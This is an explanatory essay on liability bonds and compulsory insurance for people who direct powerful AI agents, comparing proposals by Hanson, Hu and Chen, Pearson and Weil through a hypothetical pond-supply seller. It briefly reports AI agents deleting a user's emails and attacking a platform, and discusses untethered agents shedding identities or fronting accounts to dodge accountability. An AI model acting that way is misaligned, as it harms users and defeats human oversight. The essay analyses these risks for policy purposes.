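# Liability bonds and compulsory insurance as checks on reckless users of powerful AI

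## What are reckless principals, liability bonds and compulsory insurance?

Liability bonds and compulsory insurance both require people to arrange in advance to pay for harm they might do to others. Someone who posts a liability bond puts up money or a guarantee and forfeits it if they cause the harm. Compulsory insurance bars people from a risky activity, such as driving, until an insurer has agreed to pay their victims up to a stated amount. Governments already impose such rules on builders and motorists. A newer idea would extend them to individuals who act through powerful AI systems, in the hope that private insurers would then do much of what a safety regulator does.

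Suppose a man who sells pond supplies tells his AI system to develop a cheap microbe that eats algae, hire a laboratory to grow it, and sell it across the county. He expects a profit of $200,000. The system estimates a one in a hundred chance that the microbe will wash downstream, survive, and contaminate a town's drinking water, at a cost of about $50 million in illness and repairs. A $40,000 field test would cut that chance to one in a thousand. The man doesn't want anyone to fall ill, but he wants to start selling by June, so he tells the system to skip the test.

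He is the principal, the person an AI system acts for and takes instructions from. The system is his delegate and has broad authority. The damage to the town is an external harm because it falls on people who had no say in the project and get none of the profit. With a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million in damage, the untested microbe costs strangers $500,000 on average and earns him $200,000. Without the system, he would have needed a microbiologist, who might have refused.

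The case is invented, but people already hand personal tasks to AI agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists cases that went badly wrong, including an agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face. In those cases the agents misbehaved, whereas the pond seller's delegate does what he tells it to do, and the danger comes from his instruction.

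### Four kinds of person

A careless pond seller would never have thought about the river. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, treats a person as negligent who should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and as reckless who "consciously disregards" one. By that test the man in the example is reckless: he accepts a serious risk to others for his own gain, without wanting the harm itself. Capable delegates may turn a good many careless people into reckless ones, since a principal who has read the warning can no longer plead ignorance. (A principal who orders his delegate to stop sending warnings looks reckless too.)

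The man may also be judgment-proof, meaning that he could not pay the full damages a court might order. A scrupulous person can be judgment-proof as easily as a reckless one. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either takes everything.

Undeterrable actors are people whom no later penalty will stop, because they want to cause the harm or do not expect to be alive when the penalty comes. Even writers who are hopeful about markets treat them as a separate case. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a society in which everyone has a personal AI advocate that negotiates with other people's advocates over noise, fumes and building plans, but he concedes that someone planning to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with".

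Bonds or insurance could work on some of these people and fail on others, so each type needs to be assessed separately. A careless person might first learn of the danger from an insurer's quote. A reckless person will weigh the premium against the profit. Compulsion matters most for judgment-proof people, who have little reason to fear damages and so, as Shavell's paper shows, little reason to insure voluntarily. An undeterrable actor does not care about the price, so a bond or insurance rule could stop that person only if insurers recognised the plan and refused cover, and if the refusal kept the person from going ahead.

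### How liability works before anything has happened

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, the pond seller pays for the spoiled water whether or not he took care. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the court requires.

A court acts only after the water has gone bad, but the prospect of liability affects the man's decision about the test beforehand. If he expects to pay for all the harm he causes, the untested microbe brings in $200,000 against an average bill of $500,000, so he would do better not to use it. The test costs $40,000 and lowers the average bill to $50,000, leaving him $110,000 ahead. He therefore runs the test even if he doesn't care about the town. A negligence rule leads him to the same choice, because the $40,000 test frees him from all liability, provided the court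 would accept it as due care.

Even after the test, there is one chance in a thousand of disaster. Under negligence the town bears that risk, while strict liability shifts it to the seller, who then has to consider whether the tested microbe is worth selling at all, and in how many ponds. This is one reason to pair insurance with liability that does not depend on fault, a combination that Trout (2025) also favours in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. His article concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI, and he works for a firm that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer.

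This arithmetic assumes that the man can pay and that somebody catches him. Suppose he owns $300,000, including the season's profit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing it costs him $3,000 on average, and he will not spend $40,000 to save less than that. The microbe may also be hard to trace if the river has a dozen possible sources of contamination. If he thinks the town has an even chance of finding him, he will count only half the expected bill. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, identifies these as the two main reasons why liability deters too little. Bonds and compulsory insurance address the inability to pay, but they do much less about culprits whom nobody can find.

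### Who puts up the money, and who loses it

The simplest bond is a cash deposit. To get a licence in California, a building contractor must post $25,000 with the Contractors State License Board (CSLB). CSLB's *A Guide to Contractor License Bonds* (2025) allows him to use a cashier's cheque, so he puts up his own money before he starts work. If he breaks the licensing laws and a homeowner is harmed as a result, a court can order the board to pay the homeowner from his deposit.

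Most contractors go to a surety instead. A surety is a third party that guarantees someone else's obligation and pays if that person does not. The contractor pays the surety company a premium, the company puts up the guarantee, and when a homeowner's claim holds up the company pays it. Then the company turns to the contractor for the money. According to Insurance Journal's *Understanding the Claim Process for Bonds vs. Insurance* (2021), which a surety company wrote, the contractor owes this repayment whether or not he signed an agreement to that effect. (Bond documents call the contractor the "principal", as does the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds*; the word there has nothing to do with AI.)

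Under a surety bond, the contractor ultimately bears the loss unless he can't pay, in which case the surety company does. The company therefore has a reason to study an applicant's claims record, credit history, accounts and experience in the trade before it signs. *About Surety Bonding*, from the trade association NASBP, presents preventing a loss as the purpose of the arrangement.

Liability insurance permanently transfers a loss to an insurer. A driver pays a premium, which the insurer pools with the premiums of many other drivers. If the driver injures somebody, the insurer pays the victim, up to the policy's limit, and does not ask the driver to repay the money. The driver loses the premium, which he would have paid anyway, and perhaps a deductible, the first part of the claim, which he pays himself. His premium may also rise the next year. Most drivers are required to buy this insurance.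 In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on AI agents with no accountable owner, Pearson explains that motorists pay for access to an insurer's capital because nobody expects them to keep enough cash to cover a five-car pile-up.

Either device becomes compulsory when permission to operate depends on it. In California a surety company may cancel a bond after paying a claim on it, or because the contractor has stopped paying the premium. CSLB's *Bond Basics* explains that the board then suspends the licence unless a new bond arrives within 30 days. A contractor who wants to recover a licence that the board revoked for a violation must file an additional disciplinary bond, of between $25,000 and ten times the ordinary bond, and keep it on file for at least two years. Anyone who proposes bonds for AI principals has a similar arrangement in mind, in which principals must post a bond to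 get permission and those with a bad record must post a larger one. But the ordinary contractor's bond is only $25,000, which CSLB notes must cover all of a contractor's jobs together. It would pay for one two-thousandth of the damage in the pond seller's case.

### Two troubles with insurance

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If an insurer will pay the whole $50 million and never asks about the field test, the pond seller has no financial reason to run it.

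Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest people to gain most from a price set for the average. If every pond seller pays the same premium, the careful ones find it poor value and drop out, so the insurer has to charge more to the riskier sellers who stay.

Compulsory insurance keeps careful sellers from dropping out. By itself it doesn't reduce moral hazard, and it can worsen it if it pushes people into fuller cover than they would have chosen. People who post a cash bond stand to lose their own money, so they have a reason to take care, up to the amount of the bond. But hardly any individual could post $50 million. Much of the argument for compulsory insurance therefore depends on whether insurers can find out what their customers are doing.

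In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort the tools that insurers use against moral hazard and adverse selection into seven categories. They observe that these tools can affect customers much as regulation does.

### The insurer as regulator

Supporters of compulsory insurance also claim that an insurer with its own money at stake will regulate risk, and may do so better than a public agency. Suppose the law required the pond seller to insure for the full $50 million. An insurer would expect to pay out $500,000 on average for the untested microbe, so it would have to refuse him or charge at least that much, which is more than he owns. For the tested microbe, it could charge little more than $50,000. He would therefore have to run the test to get insurance, even though the law doesn't require the test itself.

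The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue make the best-known statement of the case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that regulating behaviour takes information about what people do and which precautions work, and that in several areas private insurers are better than governments at gathering and using it. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version from the Cato Institute, adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a risk such as a microbe.

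Nobody disputes that insurers sell useful advice on preventing losses. Trout, following earlier scholars, uses "the regulation thesis" for the stronger claim that buying insurance reduces harm even after accounting for the moral hazard it creates. He says that this sometimes happens and that the disagreement is over how often, how strongly and in what conditions. Supporters can point to insurers that enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, while critics can cite insurers that underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies, professionals and drivers. An individual whose AI delegate can start a new kind of project every week may be much harder for an insurer to keep track of.

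Some supporters also claim that the scheme needs no central safety authority. Krier makes the general argument while writing about bargaining between personal AI systems, though he does not propose compulsory cover. He argues that a planner in a capital city cannot have the scattered local knowledge that good decisions depend on, and so produces blunt rules. Competing insurers could in principle look at each pond and each microbe. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) expects that a registry of AI agents, some of them backed by surety bonds, would let an insurance market grow without a government mandate.

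That may be plausible for firms that want to look trustworthy to their customers, but it is hard to believe of the reckless pond seller. He gains nothing by buying cover, and if he is judgment-proof, he would be paying to protect the town against losses he would never have to pay for himself. Somebody has to require him to buy it.

"No central authority" then means only that no public office reviews each project. Courts must still decide who is liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats who pays as a matter for insurance, and who is responsible and why as a matter for liability law. The economist Robin Hanson proposes in *Who Vouches For You?* that everyone should have an insurer ready to pay the fines for any crime they commit, but even he leaves it to the state to define the crimes and set the fines. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would let insurers set premiums for an AI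 system according to how much it can do on its own, while regulators fix the minimum cover. Setting that minimum is itself a safety judgement, since someone has to decide whether a pond seller with a delegate needs cover for $25,000 or $50 million.

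## What has been proposed, and who would have to carry the cover?

A legislature could protect the town from the pond seller by requiring him to buy insurance. It could instead require cover for his delegate, so that no laboratory would deal with an uninsured one, or require the company that built the delegate to buy it. Writers have proposed all three, mostly to address other problems. The choice matters because a premium depends on the policyholder's conduct. An insurer that covers the man can charge him more for skipping tests, but the company's premium would barely reflect what he does, because he is one of its millions of customers.

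### The person: Robin Hanson's vouchers

Hanson would require everyone to carry insurance, as drivers already do, against liability for breaking the law. His scheme does not involve AI. It would replace public detectives, prosecutors and prisons with fines and private enforcement, and large fines only work if somebody can pay them. His fullest account, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias in January 2018, calls for a maximum liability of "at least a few million dollars". In his slides for a talk, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, he instead proposes cover large enough for perhaps 99 fines out of 100. Any firm that shows it can pay may act as an insurer, which Hanson calls a voucher.

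Client and voucher then bargain over terms. A client who wants a lower premium can agree in advance to prison, torture or exile if a court convicts him. He can accept a curfew, travel restrictions or an ankle bracelet, or let the voucher read his emails. He and his friends can also agree that all of them will be liable if any one of them is guilty, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others. In the short version on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes this as people choosing their own constitutional rights by contract. (The obvious objections concern privacy and fairness.)

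If the client then breaks the law, anyone may act as a bounty hunter, gathering evidence at his own expense and taking the case to court. The first to win a conviction collects a bounty from the state. The penalty is a fine for every crime except going without a voucher, which Hanson would punish severely by other means. If the client doesn't pay the fine, the voucher does, and then punishes him as their contract lays down. In this version a voucher resembles a surety company more than a motor insurer, because the client owes the money first. In the slides, the insurer pays the fine directly.

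The fine and the bounty are separate amounts because the fine gives the client and voucher a reason to prevent the crime, while the bounty gives hunters a reason to look for it. Hanson notes that the two amounts can't differ too much. If a crime carried a fine of $100,000 and a bounty of $120,000, a hunter and a voucher could arrange for a client to commit it and share the $20,000 difference. If the fine is larger than the bounty and the victim's compensation combined, the state keeps the surplus and profits from crime.

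One reader of the blog pointed out another weakness. A voucher loses money only when a court convicts its client, so vouchers "have every reason to help you get away with a crime". If *q* is the chance that a client commits a crime, *p* the chance that a hunter then proves it, and *F* the fine, the voucher expects to pay *q* × *p* × *F*. It can lower *q* by keeping its client honest or lower *p* by helping him hide the evidence, and hiding the evidence may well be cheaper.

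The slides offer a partial answer, multiplying the fine by 1/*p*. A fine that would otherwise equal the harm, *H*, becomes *H*/*p*. The voucher then expects to pay *q* × *p* × *H*/*p* = *q* × *H*, so hiding clients no longer saves money. This would also help with a pond seller who has an even chance of escaping, because his fine would double.

Estimating *p* is harder, and Hanson suggests an experiment. People would choose among about four levels of privacy, and the country would be split into about 100 regions. Occasionally, a randomly chosen region would drop to the lowest privacy level. Betting markets would forecast the crime rate in each region with and without that change. If opening everyone's records would double the rate, only about half the crimes were being discovered, and the multiplier is two. But the multiplier is set for a whole region and privacy level, so a voucher could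 still gain by wiping one client's messages, though it would have to evade another of Hanson's rules, which requires everyone to keep private records for about ten years.

The state still defines crimes, sets fines and bounties, and decides guilt in its courts. Hanson would also let the state enforce competition law against vouchers, forbid contracts that clients would be unwise to choose, subsidise premiums and offer a public insurer. Private parties investigate crimes and set the form of punishment and the limits on each client's privacy and movement.

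The pond seller is an awkward case for this scheme. Hanson thinks ordinary civil law copes with accidents and "mild sloppy selfishness" between people who have dealings with each other. He designed his system for criminals who hide themselves, their assets and the evidence. The pond seller is sloppy and selfish, but his victims are strangers downstream who may never trace the microbe to him. Much would depend on what the legislature made a crime. If releasing an untested organism were an offence with its own fine, a bounty hunter could take him to court as soon as he skipped the test, before anyone drank the water. If only contamination were a crime, his voucher would still have money at stake, but bounty hunters would have nothing to look for until people fell ill. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed testing vouching against the coming coronavirus pandemic, a harm that people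 spread without wanting to.

### Where the scheme came from

Hanson says his proposal "isn't especially original" and leaves it to historians to assign credit. *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, an unsigned web page from Extinction Bounties, tries to trace where the ideas came from. The earliest elements date to Anglo-Saxon England, where a killer's family owed money to the victim's family and the killer's relatives served as guarantors, much as an insurer would.

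Among modern writers, the idea that a crime creates a debt comes from the legal theorist Randy Barnett. In *Restitution: A New Paradigm of Criminal Justice* (1977), he argued that courts should make offenders compensate their victims and stop harming offenders for its own sake. A debt is worth only what the debtor can pay. The inference that offenders therefore need a bond or an insurer comes from the history, not from Barnett, who left enforcement to the victims or the state.

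Economists provided most of the other ideas. Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a fine transfers money, whereas a prison uses up labor and buildings. In 1974 he and George Stigler suggested letting enforcers keep the fines they collect, since an inspector who will receive the whole fine has no reason to take a smaller bribe. William Landes and Richard Posner observed a year later that blackmail is already a kind of private law enforcement. That precedent is also a warning, because the blackmailer gets paid while the crime stays hidden.

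The libertarians Murray Rothbard and David Friedman imagined insurers that would compensate clients for theft and then pursue the thief to recover the money. Hanson adapted the arrangement so that the possible offender, not the victim, holds the policy. The idea of making insurance compulsory comes from Shavell's 1986 paper on judgment-proof people, which discussed requiring anyone who might do harm to have a minimum of assets or insurance.

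The idea has since been applied to AI, but to the people who build it. Extinction Bounties describes a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, written under the name Virtual Instinct, that proposed fining people who advance AI capabilities and rewarding colleagues who report them. Hanson's "Foom Liability" proposal is also about developers.

### The agent: a stake that an insurer posts

An AI agent on an open network can cheat a customer and come back under a new name, because a new identity costs almost nothing. One remedy is to make each agent lock up money against its identity and to take away, or "slash", that money if someone proves that the agent misbehaved. Some blockchains already enforce their rules this way. A blockchain's rules are exact, so a breach is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that an agent negotiated a contract badly, and many agents would have no money to lock up.

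*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that a specialised insurer post the stake instead. The agent pays a premium and may add a smaller deposit that the insurer can seize. When the agent offers its services, it presents a certificate of cover, and customers can insist on a minimum amount or on particular insurers. Hu and Chen describe the arrangement as voluntary, although an agent would need a policy for high-stakes work.

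A customer who thinks the agent has harmed him files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer checks the agent's records, then pays or refuses. If it refuses, the customer can post a further bond, which the insurer has to match, and the dispute goes to a verifier, a decentralised arbitration service. If the verifier upholds the claim, the customer receives compensation from the insurer's stake and possibly from the agent's deposit. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen expect few disputes to reach the verifier, because both sides can predict the outcome.

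The insurer can judge a claim because the agent gives it access that nobody else has. The agent's logs might sit in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep its contents private and show that nobody has altered them. Several insurers can share the work. One tests whether users can trick the agent into unsafe behaviour, and another checks the limits on the agent's wallet, for example that it never transfers more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. A master insurer relies on both checks and posts the final bond.

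Hu and Chen ran no experiments. Their result is a proof that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from it at any stage of the dispute. Let *L* be the customer's loss and *G* the agent's one-off gain from misbehaving. *S*<sub>I</sub> is the insurer's stake, *S*<sub>A</sub> the agent's deposit, and *V* the value of the business the agent would lose in future. *B* is the bond in a dispute and *F* the verifier's fee. The proof needs three conditions:

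- *S*<sub>I</sub> ≥ *L*, so the insurer can pay;
- *S*<sub>A</sub> + *V* > *G*, so misbehaving doesn't pay;
- 2*L* + *B* > *F*, so a wronged customer will pursue a dispute.

The last of these looks unnecessary, since the loser pays the fee and a customer with a good claim always gains by pressing it. The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that everyone is rational.

The condition on misbehaviour leaves out the insurer's stake, which compensates the customer. The agent's own deposit and the prospect of more work are what restrain it. The model also treats the loss as certain once the agent misbehaves, but recklessness usually causes no harm. The pond seller saves $40,000 by skipping the test, and in 99 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong. For his delegate to lose more than $40,000 on average, its deposit and future business would have to be worth over $4 million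 together.

An even larger obstacle is that the design protects the person who gives the orders. In Hu and Chen's scheme, the user delegates a task and files a claim if it goes badly. Here the user is the pond seller, who has no complaint. Their definition of misbehaviour includes breaking constraints, leaking secrets and acting outside the agent's mandate, and his agent did none of these. The town cannot file a claim, so the insurer keeps its stake.

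The design could be changed to let outsiders claim, but it would also need rules that a principal can't waive. Hu and Chen want policies to contain constraints that a machine can check, such as one that allows an agent to use a tool only with certain inputs. Such a rule could stop a delegate from ordering live organisms without a test certificate, even if its principal told it to. Someone would still have to foresee the danger and write the rule before the pond seller tried to order the microbe.

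Hu and Chen acknowledge several unsolved problems. Agents built on the same underlying model may all fail at once, leaving the insurer to face all their claims together. An agent may change with each update, so an earlier assessment may be out of date. Insured agents may take more risks, an insurer may collude with an agent against its customers, and sealed processors can leak.

### Agents with no owner

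Both people and stakes can go missing. The pond seller might rent a server for his delegate, give it some cryptocurrency and disappear. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Its owner may set it free on purpose, die, or control it from a country that courts can't reach. An agent may also create other agents, which create more, until the link to the original owner means very little.

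Pearson explores, without recommending, whether such agents should have to hold capital that a court could seize. The threat of seizure works only if the agent still exists when the penalty is imposed, cares about losing money, and has funds the law can reach. Pearson thinks such agents would plausibly want money, since almost any goal takes computing power, which costs money.

Continued existence is more difficult. An agent is software that repeatedly calls a model, and either part can be replaced. A court might empty an account while whatever made the decision keeps running elsewhere. Pearson calls this the incidence problem. The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest a partial fix, a special kind of corporation with a digital certificate and a secret key. Whoever signs with the key acts for the corporation. But they assume the corporation has a human owner on record, and an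 untethered agent has none.

Agents would also have to register, and the most promising place to check this is where they rent computing power. Companies that rent it out could refuse any agent without a registered identity and enough capital. This check would miss agents that run openly available models on their own hardware. Another problem is that an agent would have to earn money outside the system before it could afford to enter. If the capital requirement is too high, Pearson expects activity to move to places with lower ones.

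Insurance could solve the entry problem by letting an agent pay for access to someone else's capital. But an agent that can abandon its legal identity can also abandon its claims record, so its premium would no longer reflect its behaviour. It might also pay a person with no savings to open an account on its behalf, leaving victims to sue someone who couldn't pay damages. Pearson concludes that a capital rule might make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful but would do little to restrain a malicious one. Such a rule might even teach agents to care about money and leave the greediest with the most power.

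In a note to the essay, Pearson quotes a different rule, proposed by Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center. Under this rule, before an agent may hold a wallet or make transactions, the person responsible for it should show financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do. The duty falls on a human, and of everything proposed so far this rule best fits the problem of a reckless principal, but it includes no method for calculating the amount.

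### The developer: an insurer in place of a hired verifier

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, would require the companies that build the most capable AI to carry the cover. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he opposes a popular plan in which the government licenses private "independent verification organizations" and developers hire them to do safety checks. Weil objects that developers will shop for a lenient verifier, as issuers of securities shopped for generous credit ratings before 2008.

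Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the plan, answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate. Weil replies that a public body able to catch a lenient verifier would need the expertise that governments are assumed to lack. If governments had it, they would have much less reason to hire verifiers.

Weil's preferred model is the early history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks that still works because the person who buys a product is usually the person it might hurt. AI often harms someone other than the buyer. The pond seller is satisfied with the company that built his delegate, and he would probably be less satisfied if it insisted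 on field tests.

Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and have insurers do the checking. Insurers have reason to price the risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. They could base premiums on the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely the company deployed it. Policies would last a year, but a large new training run, or a decision to publish a model so that anyone can run it, would trigger a new assessment. The developer would keep its full legal liability, whereas some versions of the verifier plan would shield a company that passes.

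A developer would choose and pay its insurer, as it would an auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. But an insurer, unlike an auditor, would have to pay the claims that result from its own leniency. This holds only within the insurable layer, the losses that private capital could pay. Weil concedes that for a catastrophe beyond that layer, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would add public oversight there, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones.

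He also says the government would need no AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent. Governments already know how to check solvency, but setting the minimum for developers requires a judgement about safety, just as it does for pond sellers.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Congress has so far taken up the plan that Weil criticises. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only the largest would have to retain licensed verifiers. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three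 years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter.

The act as introduced does not require insurance. Weil argues that it provides the necessary framework and that adding insurance would take only an amendment, but the revisions under way focus on other changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand safety incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text.

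The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the bill's future rests largely with them. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. At a panel on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), two of the three speakers doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. One of them, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, said his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their own auditors. Weil makes the same complaint, but Fiefia did not propose insurance as the remedy.

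Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a system of outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and mentions no insurance requirement. So as of early December 2026, compulsory insurance for AI developers remains a suggestion for Congress to consider.

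None of these bills would make the pond seller buy cover, but a state might still be able to require it under the FRONTIER Act. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Act's July text would bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, with exceptions that preserve general law and rules for people who deploy or use AI. A state requirement that principals carry cover would probably fall within those exceptions.

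### One reckless instruction under each rule

The proposals give quite different results when the pond seller tells his delegate to skip the field test. The table assumes his state has adopted one of them and nothing else.

| Who must have cover | Who pays for the town's water | Who can see the risk | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller (Hanson) | The seller, then his voucher up to the limit of his cover | The voucher, if his contract lets it read his delegate's messages | The voucher, through limits he has already accepted |
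| His delegate (Hu and Chen) | The delegate's insurer, if the rules let the town claim | The delegate's insurer, from its logs | The insurer, by excluding such work, or a laboratory that turns away uninsured agents |
| The developer (Weil) | The developer and its insurer, if a court blames the developer for the seller's order | The developer, while the delegate runs on its servers | The developer, by building a delegate that refuses |
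| A delegate with no owner (Pearson) | The delegate's own capital, if a court can reach it | Perhaps nobody | Whoever sells it computing power |

Hanson's rule is the best at making the reckless person pay. If the seller had $5 million of cover, it would pay for a tenth of the $50 million damage, so his voucher would want to know about the microbe in advance. But the voucher may learn of it too late. Hanson lets clients switch vouchers at will but forbids vouchers to quit before a known renewal date, so that clients aren't dropped as soon as trouble appears. A voucher that discovered the project in March, before the renewal date, would have to rely on the limits already in the contract. Hanson had in mind limits such as curfews and travel bans, which do little to restrain someone whose delegate can hire a laboratory while he stays at home.

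An insurer that covers the delegate is closest to the decision and could read the seller's instruction, the delegate's warning and the seller's order to ignore it. But if the seller uses one delegate to design the microbe and another to sell it, and each has a different insurer, neither insurer sees the whole project. An insurer that covers the seller could see the work of all his delegates.

A developer has the widest reach, because one change to its system could make every customer's delegate refuse to release untested organisms, which no voucher could do. It loses much of this power if it publishes the model, because customers can then run and alter their own copies. Its premium also does almost nothing to discourage any particular customer. Suppose it has ten million subscribers and its insurer raises its premium by $500,000, the full average cost of the untested microbe. Spread evenly,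 that adds five cents to each subscription, and the pond seller who skips the test pays the same five cents as one who runs it. To make him pay the rest, the developer would have to charge him individually, as a personal insurer would.

It is also uncertain whether the developer should owe anything. Weil's insurance pays for harms that the developer causes, but here the delegate warned its principal, who overrode it. A court might well place all the blame on the principal. Then the developer's insurer would pay nothing, and the town could recover only from the principal, who owns $300,000.

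None of these authors had this man in mind, though Rajagopalan's rule comes closest to his case because it holds a person responsible and sets the financial backing according to the agent's powers. Hanson wrote about people who commit crimes without AI, Hu and Chen about agents that fail the customers who hire them, and Weil about a small number of very large companies. Pearson considers users and mentions the thousands of people who have set up their own agents, but concentrates on cases where no one can be held responsible.

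Applying any of these schemes to individuals with powerful delegates therefore means combining parts designed separately. The seller would need to hold the policy, or the premium won't rise with his recklessness. His insurer would need something like Hu and Chen's access to the delegate's logs, or it won't know what he is doing. And because a contract clause alone can't keep a microbe out of a pond, the developer would need to make the delegate stop when the insurer withholds cover.

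## How does compulsory cover change a reckless person's choice?

If the pond seller has to hold the policy himself, skipping the field test costs him money before anyone drinks the water. The amount depends on what he owns, how much cover the law demands and what the insurer can find out. Shavell (2005) worked through these cases in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, using a model of individuals who might hurt strangers, with driving as the usual example. Like the reckless pond seller, the people in the model count other people's losses only as far as they expect to pay for them.

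### A person with little to lose

Take someone who would gain *g* from a risky activity. He can spend *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as he spends more, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*. Under strict liability he owes all of it, but he can't pay more than his assets, *y*. He therefore expects the activity to cost him

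*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. He chooses the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible, and he goes ahead if *g* is at least that large.

The cost to everyone, including him, is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. If he owns at least *h*, the two sums are equal, and his selfish choice is also best for society. If he owns less, he may make the wrong decisions about how careful to be and whether to take part at all.

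Society gains from another dollar of care as long as it lowers the expected harm by more than a dollar. Someone whose assets, *y*, are less than the harm he could cause, *h*, stops when another dollar no longer lowers his own expected loss by a dollar. He stops sooner because he multiplies the fall in risk by *y* instead of *h*. In an example from Shavell's 2000 paper, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 percent to 7 percent, which saves the potential victims $3,000 on average. It saves someone with assets of $20,000 only $600, so he doesn't take it. He would need assets of more than about $33,000 for the precaution to save him more than it costs.

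He also takes on projects too readily. Without the precaution, he loses $2,000 on average, a tenth of his $20,000, so any project that earns him more than that looks worthwhile, although it costs strangers $10,000 on average. He therefore goes ahead with projects worth between $2,000 and $10,000, which leave society poorer. Both problems get worse as people own less, and a person who owns nothing takes no care and accepts any profitable project.

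Shavell showed in 1986 that a negligence rule gives people a stronger incentive to take care. Taking the $1,000 precaution would free the man from all liability, so he takes it as long as he owns more than $10,000. But he still has no reason to consider whether the project is worth doing.

The *y* in the formula is only what a court could take from him. Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because of the law, not because they are poor. Federal law protects 75 percent of a debtor's earnings from ordinary creditors, other rules shelter home equity and retirement savings, and bankruptcy can wipe out a judgment for negligence. In his example, a homeowner can spend $90 to clear snow and remove a 1 percent chance that a visitor will suffer a $20,000 fall. Clearing it saves visitors $200 on average. An owner with less than $9,000 within a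 court's reach stands to lose less than $90 on average, so he may leave the snow.

The pond seller's $300,000 could therefore shrink to very little if most of it is in his house and pension. It could even shrink to nothing, since lawyers usually decline to sue an uninsured person who can't pay, as Gilles points out. Gilles worried less about elaborate trusts because most people can't afford them, but a delegate that drafts legal documents for free might make them affordable.

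People in this position have little reason to buy insurance unless they are required to. Shavell imagines a man with $10,000 who has a 10 percent chance of doing $50,000 of harm. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover for a fair premium of $100, he could still lose his remaining $9,900, so his expected loss, including the premium, rises to $1,090. The premium pays for extra compensation that victims could not have collected from him. Someone who dislikes risk might still insure, but only above a certain level of wealth.

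### A requirement, and an insurer who can see

Now suppose that anyone who takes up the activity must show *z* dollars, from his own assets, an insurance policy, or both together. A person who owns less than *z* buys just enough cover, *c*, for the premium π, so that the cover plus what remains of his assets comes to *z*. If the insurer can observe his care, the fair premium is *p*(*x*) × *c*. He pays that for certain, and if the accident happens he also loses everything he has left, *y* − π. Altogether he expects to pay

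*p*(*x*) × *c* + *p*(*x*) × (*y* − π) = *p*(*x*) × *z*,

because *c* + *y* − π equals *z*. So he chooses his care to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *z*. His own wealth has dropped out of the sum, and he behaves just like a person who owns *z*.

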